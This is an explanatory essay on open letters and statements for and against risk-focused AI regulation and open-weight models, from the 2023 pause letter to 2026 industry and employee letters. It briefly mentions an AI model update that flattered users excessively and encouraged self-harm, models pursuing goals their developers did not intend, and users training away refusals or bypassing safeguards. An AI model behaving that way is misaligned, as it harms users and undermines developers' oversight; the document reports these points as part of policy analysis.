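# Statements for open AI and innovation, and against risk-focused regulation

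## The warnings these statements answer, and the terms of the dispute

Since 2023, AI researchers and public figures have signed a series of letters warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Many signers want governments to control how companies build and release frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Other scientists, companies, investors and campaigners have replied with counter-statements, public declarations that defend openness in AI, fast technical progress, or both against the warnings and the rules proposed in response.

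Most counter-statements oppose risk-focused regulation, meaning rules to prevent severe harm from advanced models, such as licences, mandatory tests before release, or a power to block a model. Some of their signatories want stricter rules of other kinds, and a few also signed the warnings.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, is dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most advanced language model. The signatories asked all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to cover every key developer and be verifiable by outsiders, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts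 would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The signatories worried about propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization". They said they did not want to stop AI development in general, only the race towards ever larger and less predictable models. The letter now has 31,810 signatures. Early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. No major lab announced a pause.

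The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May 2023. In one 22-word sentence, the signatories ask that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" become "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre, a research and advocacy non-profit, kept it short to make such fears easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. This time the chief executives of the leading labs signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed too. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta, which would soon become the best-known advocate of releasing models openly, had not signed.

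In 2025 the Future of Life Institute began collecting signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public backs it. The latest count is 134,015 signatures. A counter-statement from 2026 therefore has this call to answer as well as the two texts of 2023.

### What the warners asked governments to do

The extinction statement contains no policies, but the pause letter lists a few: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, and liability for harm. Over the following months, researchers and executives turned these into proposals that a legislature could act on.

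Altman appeared before the US Senate that May and proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025). In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out a fuller scheme. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once many people have access, and that models can spread fast enough to escape any safeguard. It called for safety standards, a duty on frontier developers to register and report, and enforcement, possibly through a licence to deploy a model or even to develop one.

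They did not think that any model then in use was dangerous enough to need this, but they advised assuming that the next generation might be. The scheme is meant to apply before anyone has demonstrated the harm, which is a large part of what critics object to. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the most recent big counter-statement, backed by multiple companies, calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

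To decide which models such rules cover, Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with a compute threshold, so that the rules would apply to any model trained with more than some very large amount of computing power. They conceded that better data and algorithms can substitute for raw computing power, so the threshold would need revising. The case for using compute is mostly practical. The Future of Life Institute pointed out in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for governments, that compute is easier to measure than talent or data, and that the supply chain for AI chips is highly centralised. It wanted governments to make access to large amounts of compute conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment, a much stronger measure than using compute to decide who must file paperwork.

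Both groups wanted tests before release. The institute proposed that accredited outside auditors certify powerful general-purpose systems before anyone could deploy them. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a risk assessment, with outside experts involved, to determine how a developer may release a model. The assessment could allow unrestricted release or rule out release entirely, but they expected that it would often allow release with some restrictions.

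Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the proposal that affects open developers most directly, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They granted that open release had so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI, but they expected the risks to outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models in the near future. They recommended that developers not release those models openly, at least at first. Researchers and auditors could get controlled access instead. Since developers might not hold back voluntarily, governments would need licences, fines or liability law to make them.

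### What it means to publish the weights

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful text, and it accounts for nearly all of the expense of making the model. Anyone who has the weights and adequate hardware can run and change the model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is an open-weight model because anyone can download its roughly 120 billion weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, put the downloads at more than 3 million a month. OpenAI also has closed models, such as GPT-4o, whose weights stayed private and which people could use only through the company's service.

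A closed model runs on the company's computers, so the company can see both what users type and what the model answers. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman said that OpenAI used automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, and could then warn a user or take enforcement action.

Someone who has downloaded gpt-oss-120b can do several things that no such service allows:

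- Run it on their own hardware, where the developer sees nothing. A hospital might want this for patient records, and a criminal for other reasons.
- Remove any filter that screens questions and answers. Filters are separate programs, so a user who runs the model can simply leave them out.
- Fine-tune it without supervision, which means continuing the training on examples of their own choosing. The same technique can teach the model a minority language or train away its refusals. Some closed services offer fine-tuning too, but through the company's own system.
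- Open it up and study or edit the internal computation directly.
- Copy it, pass it on, and go on using it whatever the developer later decides.

The last of these causes the most trouble for regulators. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. As Casper and colleagues point out, it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b. Hugging Face could take the files down, which would stop many casual users, but copies would remain on other people's machines.

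Keeping a model closed does not guarantee safety, because users can write prompts that bypass its safeguards and thieves can steal its weights. Meta gave only selected people access to its first LLaMA model, but the weights leaked onto the internet in March 2023.

How much the difference matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at only several months. On either estimate, an ability that only a few companies can offer this year is likely to appear in downloadable models fairly soon.

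Open weights also explain why an argument about catastrophe turned so quickly into one about openness. Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards that include a duty to keep monitoring a model after deployment and to update its safeguards when new dangers come to light. A company with a closed model can comply, but a developer who has published the weights can only offer an improved version, not make anyone install it. A law that applied this duty strictly could therefore rule out open release without mentioning it.

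### Open weights and open source

People often call gpt-oss-120b and models like it "open source", and the "oss" in the name suggests that label. The stricter standard for open-source AI requires the code and information about the training data as well as the weights, all under a free licence. gpt-oss-120b does not meet it, because OpenAI released the model under a permissive licence but withheld the training data and training code. Outsiders can change the model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it.

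Meta's Llama models are further from the standard, because their licence also restricts what users may do. Such restrictions may have little effect in practice. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Llama models were used in Chinese military work despite an explicit prohibition in the licence.

Both sides of the dispute often use "open-source" loosely. Seger and colleagues, for instance, use it for any model that a developer makes freely and publicly available. Most of the arguments over dangerous capabilities are about the model's weights.

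### The counter-statements by date

The main ones from June 2023 onwards are these:

- 6 June 2023: Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, publishes the essay "Why AI Will Save the World".
- July 2023: BCS, the British professional body for computing, organises an open letter calling AI a force for good and no existential threat.
- 16 October 2023: Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto".
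- 31 October 2023: Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appears on the eve of the first international AI safety summit; it now has 1,821 signatures.
- 27 November 2023: Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, publishes "My techno-optimism", a case for speeding up defensive technology.
- 23 July 2024: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta publishes "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward".
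- 5 January 2025: Buterin returns to his proposal in "d/acc: one year later".
- April 2025: the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor publish the essay "AI as Normal Technology".
- 24 July 2026: technology companies publish "Open Weights and American AI Leadership"; more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

The 2026 letter came amid talk of a US ban on Chinese open models, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI joined the signatories after publication, a shift from 2023, when Altman proposed a licensing agency. By May 2025 he was already asking the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down". Anthropic did not sign. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that the company replied three days later, denying that it had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models but repeating its fear that people would misuse powerful models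 for cyberattacks or biological attacks. The next day, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies issued another warning, asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

### Three positions that people run together

Some of the signatories doubt that AI poses any catastrophic risk. The best known is probably Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023 and signed Mozilla's statement. He shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but disagrees with both about the risk. He thinks language models are far from the sort of system that could take over, and that engineers will be able to keep more advanced ones under control. Someone with these doubts can still support strict rules on the use of AI in areas such as hiring or lending.

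Others accept that the risk is real and think openness reduces it. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, signed both the extinction statement and Mozilla's. The two are compatible, since a person can believe that AI might kill a great many people and also believe that outside scrutiny is the best way to catch the problem, or that it is more dangerous for a handful of companies to keep their models secret. Buterin is close to this position. He takes extinction seriously, but puts more weight on building defences than on openness.

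Others oppose most regulation of technology, including AI. Andreessen's manifesto is the obvious example. He also doubts the warnings of catastrophe, so readers tend to group him with LeCun, but his main objection is to the precautionary principle in general, the idea that society should hold a technology back until someone shows it to be safe.

These positions are worth separating because different evidence bears on each. A model that could reliably guide a novice through making a pathogen should weaken LeCun's position considerably. It would weaken Tang's much less, unless open weights also turned out to help attackers more than defenders. Andreessen could accept both findings and still argue that delay causes more deaths than it prevents.

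Signatures do not reliably show who holds which view. Andreessen's firm, Mozilla and OpenAI all signed the July 2026 letter, and so agreed that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

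## Open letters for open AI, from Mozilla in 2023 to the industry letter of 2026

The two main open letters for openness in AI have quite different signatories. In 2023 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected signatures from individuals at universities, campaign groups, governments and start-ups. Nvidia and Microsoft collected signatures from companies for the 2026 letter, and Mozilla was among the first 25 organisations to sign it.

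Other groups had published letters earlier in 2023. In April, LAION, a German association for open AI research, and its supporters asked in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* that the EU's draft AI Act spare open-source models some of the rules meant for closed services. LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), published in September with Yann LeCun among its supporters, called for regulating applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. A letter that BCS circulated that summer, signed by more than 1,370 people, denied that AI is an existential threat but asked for professional standards and "fully resourced regulation".

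### The Mozilla statement, step by step

Mozilla's statement came out the day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI and the day before the UK's AI Safety Summit opened. The following week, in the Mozilla blog post *A Third Way on AI* (2023), Mark Surman of Mozilla and a fellow signatory welcomed the order as practical but complained that the summit had begun with existential risk and leaned towards letting AI companies regulate themselves.

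The statement is about 350 words long. The signatories begin by saying that openness, transparency and broad access to AI should be "a global priority". The Center for AI Safety had used the same phrase about the risk of extinction five months earlier, so the signatories probably chose it deliberately.

They then concede that malicious people can abuse openly available models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. They answer that the same is true of proprietary technology. They also say they have seen "time and time again" that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, but give no examples. The comparison with proprietary technology doesn't show that open models are equally safe, since both can carry risks while one carries far more.

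Mozilla and the other signatories reject the view that tight proprietary control of AI models is "the only path" to protection from society-scale harm, calling it "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Few of the people asking for restrictions held quite that view. Seger and colleagues, for example, wanted some models kept closed but would have given outside researchers and auditors access to them. Someone could sign Mozilla's statement and still agree with Seger and colleagues that a particular model should be kept closed.

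The signatories then warn that history shows rushing towards "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and hurt competition and innovation, but they don't say which history or regulation they mean. In the blog post, Surman and his co-author object specifically to licences for large language models, quoting Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that licensing would increase concentration and might make the risks worse. They support other regulation, though, and list "well-designed regulation" first among their three levers for responsible AI. They also want governments to enforce competition law before the largest companies buy up or shut down their rivals. In a written statement to the US Senate the next day, Surman also called for comprehensive privacy legislation and stronger enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

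The signatories then set out three aims for investment in open approaches:

1. Help outsiders understand what AI can do and what harm it causes, through independent research and shared knowledge.
2. Increase public scrutiny and accountability, by helping regulators adopt tools to monitor large AI systems.
3. Make it easier for new developers to enter the field, provided they want to build AI responsibly.

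None of these aims requires a government to permit any particular release. The aim about accountability relies on regulators watching large AI systems closely, so it is hard to read the statement as a call for no oversight.

The signatories admit that they disagree, including about "how open source AI should be managed and released". They also mention an unsettled debate about what "open" means for AI. Signing therefore commits someone to openness of some kind, but readers can't infer from it whether that person would publish the weights of the next frontier model.

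### Why such different people signed

Some of Mozilla's signatories had an obvious professional interest in open models: LeCun at Meta, three people from the French developer Mistral, the chief technologist of Hugging Face, and Anjney Midha of Marc Andreessen's investment firm. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI start-ups, also signed.

Other signatories had spent years criticising the AI industry. Amba Kak signed for AI Now, a research institute that studies the power of technology companies, and Joy Buolamwini signed for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The list also includes the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa, the Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales, the security expert Bruce Schneier and France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot.

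Their views on regulation differed widely. Around the time of the same summit, the AI Now Institute joined other campaign groups in calling for regulation to protect the public. The groups wanted AI systems examined where people use them, and objected to companies assessing their own systems. For AI Now, then, openness is largely a way for outsiders to check on companies. Mistral's business depends on being free to publish models and compete with bigger companies.

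Both camps could sign the statement because they share an opponent, the few companies that control the leading models and most of what the public knows about them, and because the statement uses "openness" loosely. The term covers published weights, access for auditors and ordinary open science, and the signatories didn't have to choose among them. AI Now could sign for the accountability and Mistral for the lower barriers to entry.

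This breadth is evidence that in late 2023 the objection to closed control of AI extended well beyond companies that would profit from open models, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the 1,821 signatories thought open release was safe.

### The economists and the letter to the Commerce Department

Mozilla's next two efforts had narrower audiences and more careful arguments.

Thirty economists and related experts, including David Autor, Susan Athey and the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin, signed Mozilla's undated *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*. They expect open-source AI to help new companies enter the market, and to serve non-profits that can't afford closed models or can't justify the expense for an unproven use.

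The economists' main precedent is encryption. In the early days of the commercial internet, many politicians feared that widespread encryption would help malicious people communicate in secret. Governments eventually accepted it because international e-commerce depended on it, and the economists think most observers now agree that the harm has been small compared with the benefits. This is a fair warning against overreacting to a new technology, but it is limited evidence about AI, because encryption hides what people tell each other, while the worry about advanced models is that they will help people do things they couldn't do before.

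The economists are clearer than the 2023 signatories about what "safety" means. They distinguish making AI products work safely, where they consider open source "generally a boon", from preventing malicious misuse, where they report a "vigorous debate" over whether wider access creates new risks. The general claim that scrutiny makes technology safer does not make this distinction. The economists leave the debate about misuse open but still conclude that open-source AI would bring its benefits at "very low cost", which would follow only if that debate were settled in their favour.

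The more detailed document, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*, is from 25 March 2024. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, organised it in reply to a Commerce Department agency's request for public comments. Biden's order had told the department to gather views on models with widely available weights. Twenty-three organisations and 24 academics signed the reply, including the National Fair Housing Alliance and the free-market R Street Institute.

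The signatories make three points. First, they say open models have large benefits, including for civil rights, since regulators and journalists can test them for discrimination. Second, they say policy should rest on clear evidence of marginal risk, which is the risk that an open model adds to what closed models and older technologies already pose. If someone claims that open models make disinformation easier, for instance, the government should compare them with closed image generators and with Photoshop. Third, they say the response to a well-defined marginal risk should be tailored to that risk. They prefer enforcing existing law against particular harms, and in a footnote they cite a proposal to screen customers who buy biological sequences.

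They worried most about broad export controls on model weights, which they thought would be damaging and perhaps impractical. Such controls might also be unconstitutional, they thought, because US courts have treated published encryption source code as protected speech. They also wanted measures of risk that don't rely on computing power alone.

The signatories conceded more than Mozilla did in its own statement. They wrote that they "do not claim that openness is always beneficial", and accepted that it may make some risks worse. They asked for more research into open approaches, better standards for testing and releasing open models, and a say for the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science as well as those concerned with national security.

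In its announcement, Mozilla (2024) accused companies that keep their models closed of having a "clear agenda" to stifle competition and limit oversight. The joint letter contains no such accusation, presumably because some signatories would not have signed a letter that included it.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

The next big letter was prompted by a Chinese model, Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), it came near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than its competitors. Lawfare reported independent rankings that put it third on one general index, second on another, and first on a coding leaderboard. Moonshot conceded that the best proprietary models were still ahead. The company promised to release the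 weights on 27 July, so the argument about what to do with them began before anyone could download them.

Four days after the announcement, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the US government might ban such models. According to the report, some officials had tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models in 2025, but colleagues who feared stifling innovation had stopped them, and Kimi K3 was now reviving the effort. Even without a formal ban, purchasing rules and public pressure could persuade American companies to drop Chinese models.

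The threat was narrower than some of the reaction to it. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, an expert said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such, and that officials were worried about Chinese models, most of which happen to be open. But an unnamed source told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies approached the administration every few months with an idea for banning open-source models. The claim comes from only one source, but it helps explain why companies thought they had to defend all open-weight models.

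Almost 200 small companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the email provider Proton, asked President Trump not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" followed later that week, on 24 July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X.

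### The industry letter's case for open weights

The signatories begin by saying that in the 1980s, the pioneers of open-source software challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet and underlies systems that the US military uses. They think the United States faces "a similar choice" with AI, and that its leadership will depend more on whether AI spreads into every sector than on who has the best model.

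Their main reasons are economic:

- Access. Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one themselves or paying frontier prices for every task. They can keep the most expensive models for the hardest problems.
- Competition. When many organisations can adapt and deploy advanced models, there is more rivalry among model developers, and also among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. The signatories expect prices to fall and the gains to spread.
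- Control. A customer that holds the weights can keep its data to itself, adapt the model and avoid depending on a single provider.

The 2026 signatories turn to safety only after this. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This admission is more serious than the one in 2023, when Mozilla's signatories treated the risks of open models as risks that closed models share. The 2026 signatories call them "distinct".

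They answer that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. They also argue that closed models aren't automatically safe, because thieves can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. In their view, relying on a few closed models makes each one a single point of failure, while open weights let many researchers look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They conclude only that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety.

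The signatories cite no studies or figures for these claims, whereas the letter to the Commerce Department had 16 footnotes. The claims may still be true, but the letter is better evidence of what the industry wants than of how risky open models are.

They ask policymakers for four things:

- cheaper or wider access to computing power for start-ups and researchers
- public investment in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation
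- no "premature restrictions" on open models that would stifle competition or drive innovation abroad
- attention to the applications that companies build on top of models

The signatories don't define the key word, "premature", so someone who never wants restrictions on open weights could sign, and so could someone who would accept them once a model proved able to help make a pathogen. The signatories favour evaluation and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but they don't say who should do the testing, whether the law should require it, or what should happen to a model that fails. Their preference for acting on demonstrated harms suggests that most would resist licensing in advance.

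The argument about American leadership also has a gap, because it does not rule out a ban on Chinese models. Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the signatories never mention China or Moonshot. One of them, Michele Catasta, the president of the coding company Replit, did discuss Chinese models with Forlini (2026). In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, he said that a ban would set "an awful precedent", and welcomed the pressure that Chinese models put on prices. Yet a policymaker could accept the whole case for building a strong American ecosystem and still want to keep Chinese models out, in the hope that American developers would fill the gap. The case against a ban needs a further step, for example that American start-ups would suffer badly while they waited for a domestic alternative, as the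 small companies had argued days earlier.

A week before the letter, China's president, Xi Jinping, had also used the language of openness, calling for global cooperation on AI and warning against invoking national security too broadly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, thought this was a problem for the American companies because they were now making much the same case as Beijing.

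### The passage on distillation

The letter includes a long paragraph about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This is the oddest part of the letter for a reader who doesn't know that week's news. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had just accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's closed model Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions.

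The signatories call distillation a widely used technique for improving and evaluating models, and part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology. They ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. But they accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, and want targeted legal and commercial measures against them.

Willison found this the only surprising part of the letter. It is a limited defence of Moonshot, because it depends on which distillation counts as unlawful. Nobody would object to a developer distilling its own large model into a smaller one. The signatories would presumably condemn some cases where a developer breaks a rival's terms of service by collecting outputs on a huge scale through thousands of accounts, but they don't say where the line is, and Anthropic was able to endorse their proposed remedy.

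### From 25 signatories to more than 270

The first version of the letter, which Microsoft and Nvidia led, has 25 signatories. They include Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic did not sign that version.

Early reports focused on who had not signed. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* presented the letter as the rest of the industry lining up against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies that would gain most from a crackdown on open models. That was a reasonable reading on the first day, but Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed within three days, though both sell mostly closed models. The longer list that Microsoft published afterwards also includes Amazon and SpaceX, whose owner, Elon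 Musk, had already endorsed the letter on X. Of the best-known American developers of closed models, only Anthropic did not sign.

Willison gave the total number of signatories as 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft announced more than 270 a day later. Almost all are companies, many of which would benefit commercially from open models.

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays a New York Times account of how the letter was prepared, partly in private. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta reportedly feared that OpenAI and Anthropic might persuade the White House to restrict Chinese rivals, and worked out a counter-argument in messages, phone calls and video conferences. If the account is right, Google backed the letter's case before signing it, and OpenAI signed a letter that competitors had organised partly in response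 to OpenAI's lobbying.

People from Mozilla, Mistral and Hugging Face signed the 2023 letter, and all three organisations are on the 2026 list. AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, Access Now and the Center for Democracy and Technology were also represented in 2023 but are missing from the later list. One explanation is that the organisers wanted companies, so campaigners may never have had the chance to sign. But campaigners would also have found the 2026 text harder to accept, because it does not mention civil rights or holding companies to account, and does not ask for stronger regulators.

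The administration held off on broad action for the time being, and in August it left open models out of its new AI framework, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported. The letter may well have helped, though some officials had favoured open weights all along.

### Anthropic's reply

Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. On 27 July, Dario Amodei set out the company's position. He denied the accusation and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

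Amodei's argument against a ban starts from two fears. The greater is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression at home. This danger doesn't depend on whether the model is open. The worst case might be a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. The lesser fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Amodei thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would achieve nothing, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to carry out such attacks.

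Instead he wants three measures:

1. Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips of its own to overtake the United States without American ones.
2. Crack down on distillation at industrial scale, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
3. Require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities.

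He agrees with much of the industry letter, including that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He also prefers targeted rules on distillation. He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

The real conflict with the letter is over mandatory tests before release, which are a clear case of risk-focused regulation. Such a test could keep an open model off the market but allow the closed version of the same model, because a closed service can monitor its users. Anthropic can therefore oppose a ban on open weights as a category and still support a rule that would stop particular open releases. The signatories oppose "premature restrictions". Whether this rule is one depends on how much evidence of danger they would want first,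 and Amodei says the tests should supply that evidence.

He acknowledges that the tests he proposes would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since China also has reason to fear them. Until then, his proposal is open to an objection close to the one he makes against a ban, because an American testing law could keep a dangerous Chinese model out of American businesses but couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing the weights.

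It is less clear how well the denial fits with Anthropic's lobbying. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. The denial and the report could both be true, because the controls on chips and distillation that Amodei openly says he wants would restrict Chinese developers without banning open weights.

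Anthropic had itself recently objected to a restriction on AI models. In June, a US export-control order led it to switch off two of its own models worldwide, and it protested that other companies' models had the same capability. The Next Web noted that this protest resembled the letter's argument that restricting one kind of capable model takes it away only from people who obey the rules.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

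On 28 July, the day after Amodei's reply, employees of the leading AI companies published a very different letter, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a coordinated slowdown. The employees write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argue that society may need a way to buy time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and the tools for doing it together do not exist.

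They are not asking for a slowdown now, which is the main difference from the 2023 pause letter and probably made signing much easier. Someone who thinks a slowdown is unnecessary today, and may never be needed, can still want the option to slow down later.

Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the list had 1,134 names on the first day. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao of Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy that a GitHub user saved that day, includes 267 anonymous signatories. Mowshowitz quotes a rough estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed. So the letter is good evidence of concern among senior researchers, but not of what most employees think.

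Some of the people most worried about AI found the text too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, called it decent by the standards of 2024 but complained that it played down the danger. Mowshowitz replied that a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer prominent signatories.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' letter as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Within a few days, OpenAI had thus supported both open weights and preparations for a slowdown. The two positions don't contradict each other as written, because the employees do not mention open weights and the signatories of the industry letter do not discuss the speed of AI research. They could conflict in practice,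 because any agreed pace would have to bind every developer at the frontier, and published weights would give developers outside the agreement an advanced model to build on. OpenAI said that it hoped to work on the tools with other labs and "the open-source community", but did not explain how the tools would apply to open models.

The differences between the statement that Mozilla organised and the letter that Microsoft hosts are easiest to see side by side:

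| | Joint statement, 2023 | Industry letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 1,821 people, including researchers, campaigners, politicians and company staff | More than 270 companies and organisations, up from 25 on the first day |
| Main reasons | Scrutiny makes technology safer; closed control and bad regulation concentrate power | Access, competition and customer control; US leadership; defenders need capable models |
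| Risks conceded | Malicious use and careless deployment, which closed models share | Loss of control after release; modified versions that are hard to trace or reverse |
| Requests | Independent research, monitoring tools for regulators, lower barriers for responsible developers | Computing power, shared datasets and tools, no premature restrictions, targeted rules on unlawful extraction from closed models |

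## Techno-optimist manifestos and the argument from the cost of delay

Marc Andreessen's two texts of 2023 went much further than the open letters, which had to be acceptable to hundreds of signatories. Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which backs many AI companies. He thinks that AI will do enormous good, that most fears about it are irrational, and that slowing it down will kill people. The claim about deaths matters most for policy, and fairly simple arithmetic can test it.

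### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen published "Why AI will save the world" on the website of a16z in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, he wrote it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He argues that human intelligence improves almost every outcome in life, including health and income, and that AI can give everyone more of it. He therefore calls developing and spreading AI "a moral obligation".

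He then goes through five fears about AI and rejects four of them:

- AI will kill everyone. He calls this a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. It has no goals, he says, because it isn't alive.
- AI will ruin society with hate speech and misinformation. He thinks that any system for restricting such output keeps expanding, until a small elite decides what AI may say.
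- AI will take all the jobs. He replies that higher productivity lowers prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things and so creates new work.
- AI will make inequality much worse. He expects the owners of AI to sell it to as many people as possible, because that is how they will make the most money.

He accepts one of the fears, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He thinks a ban would be futile because anyone can learn to build AI, so he wants governments to enforce existing criminal law and use AI for defence. He says the greatest danger is that China will come to dominate AI.

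Andreessen's answer on extinction is weak. The people he is answering worry that a system trained to pursue an objective will pursue it in ways its developers did not intend, which a program can do without being alive or wanting anything. He does fairly ask them what observation would prove them wrong. Many of the 2023 warnings were vague about this, though Andreessen is also vague about what would change his own mind.

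Andreessen ends the essay by proposing that large companies and start-ups be free to build AI as fast as they can, and that open-source AI face no regulatory barriers. He also accuses some companies of using the panic over AI to win protection from competitors.

### "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

Four months later Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, extended the case from AI to technology in general. Most of its paragraphs are a sentence or two long, and many begin with "We believe". The argument under the slogans goes roughly like this:

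1. Everything good depends on economic growth. Growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, which leaves technology.
2. Free markets direct technology well, because prices carry information that no central planner has. Inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create, by an estimate from the economist William Nordhaus, and everyone else gets the rest.
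3. AI is a "universal problem solver" that could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics.
4. Slowing AI therefore costs lives, and Andreessen calls the deaths that it could have prevented "a form of murder".

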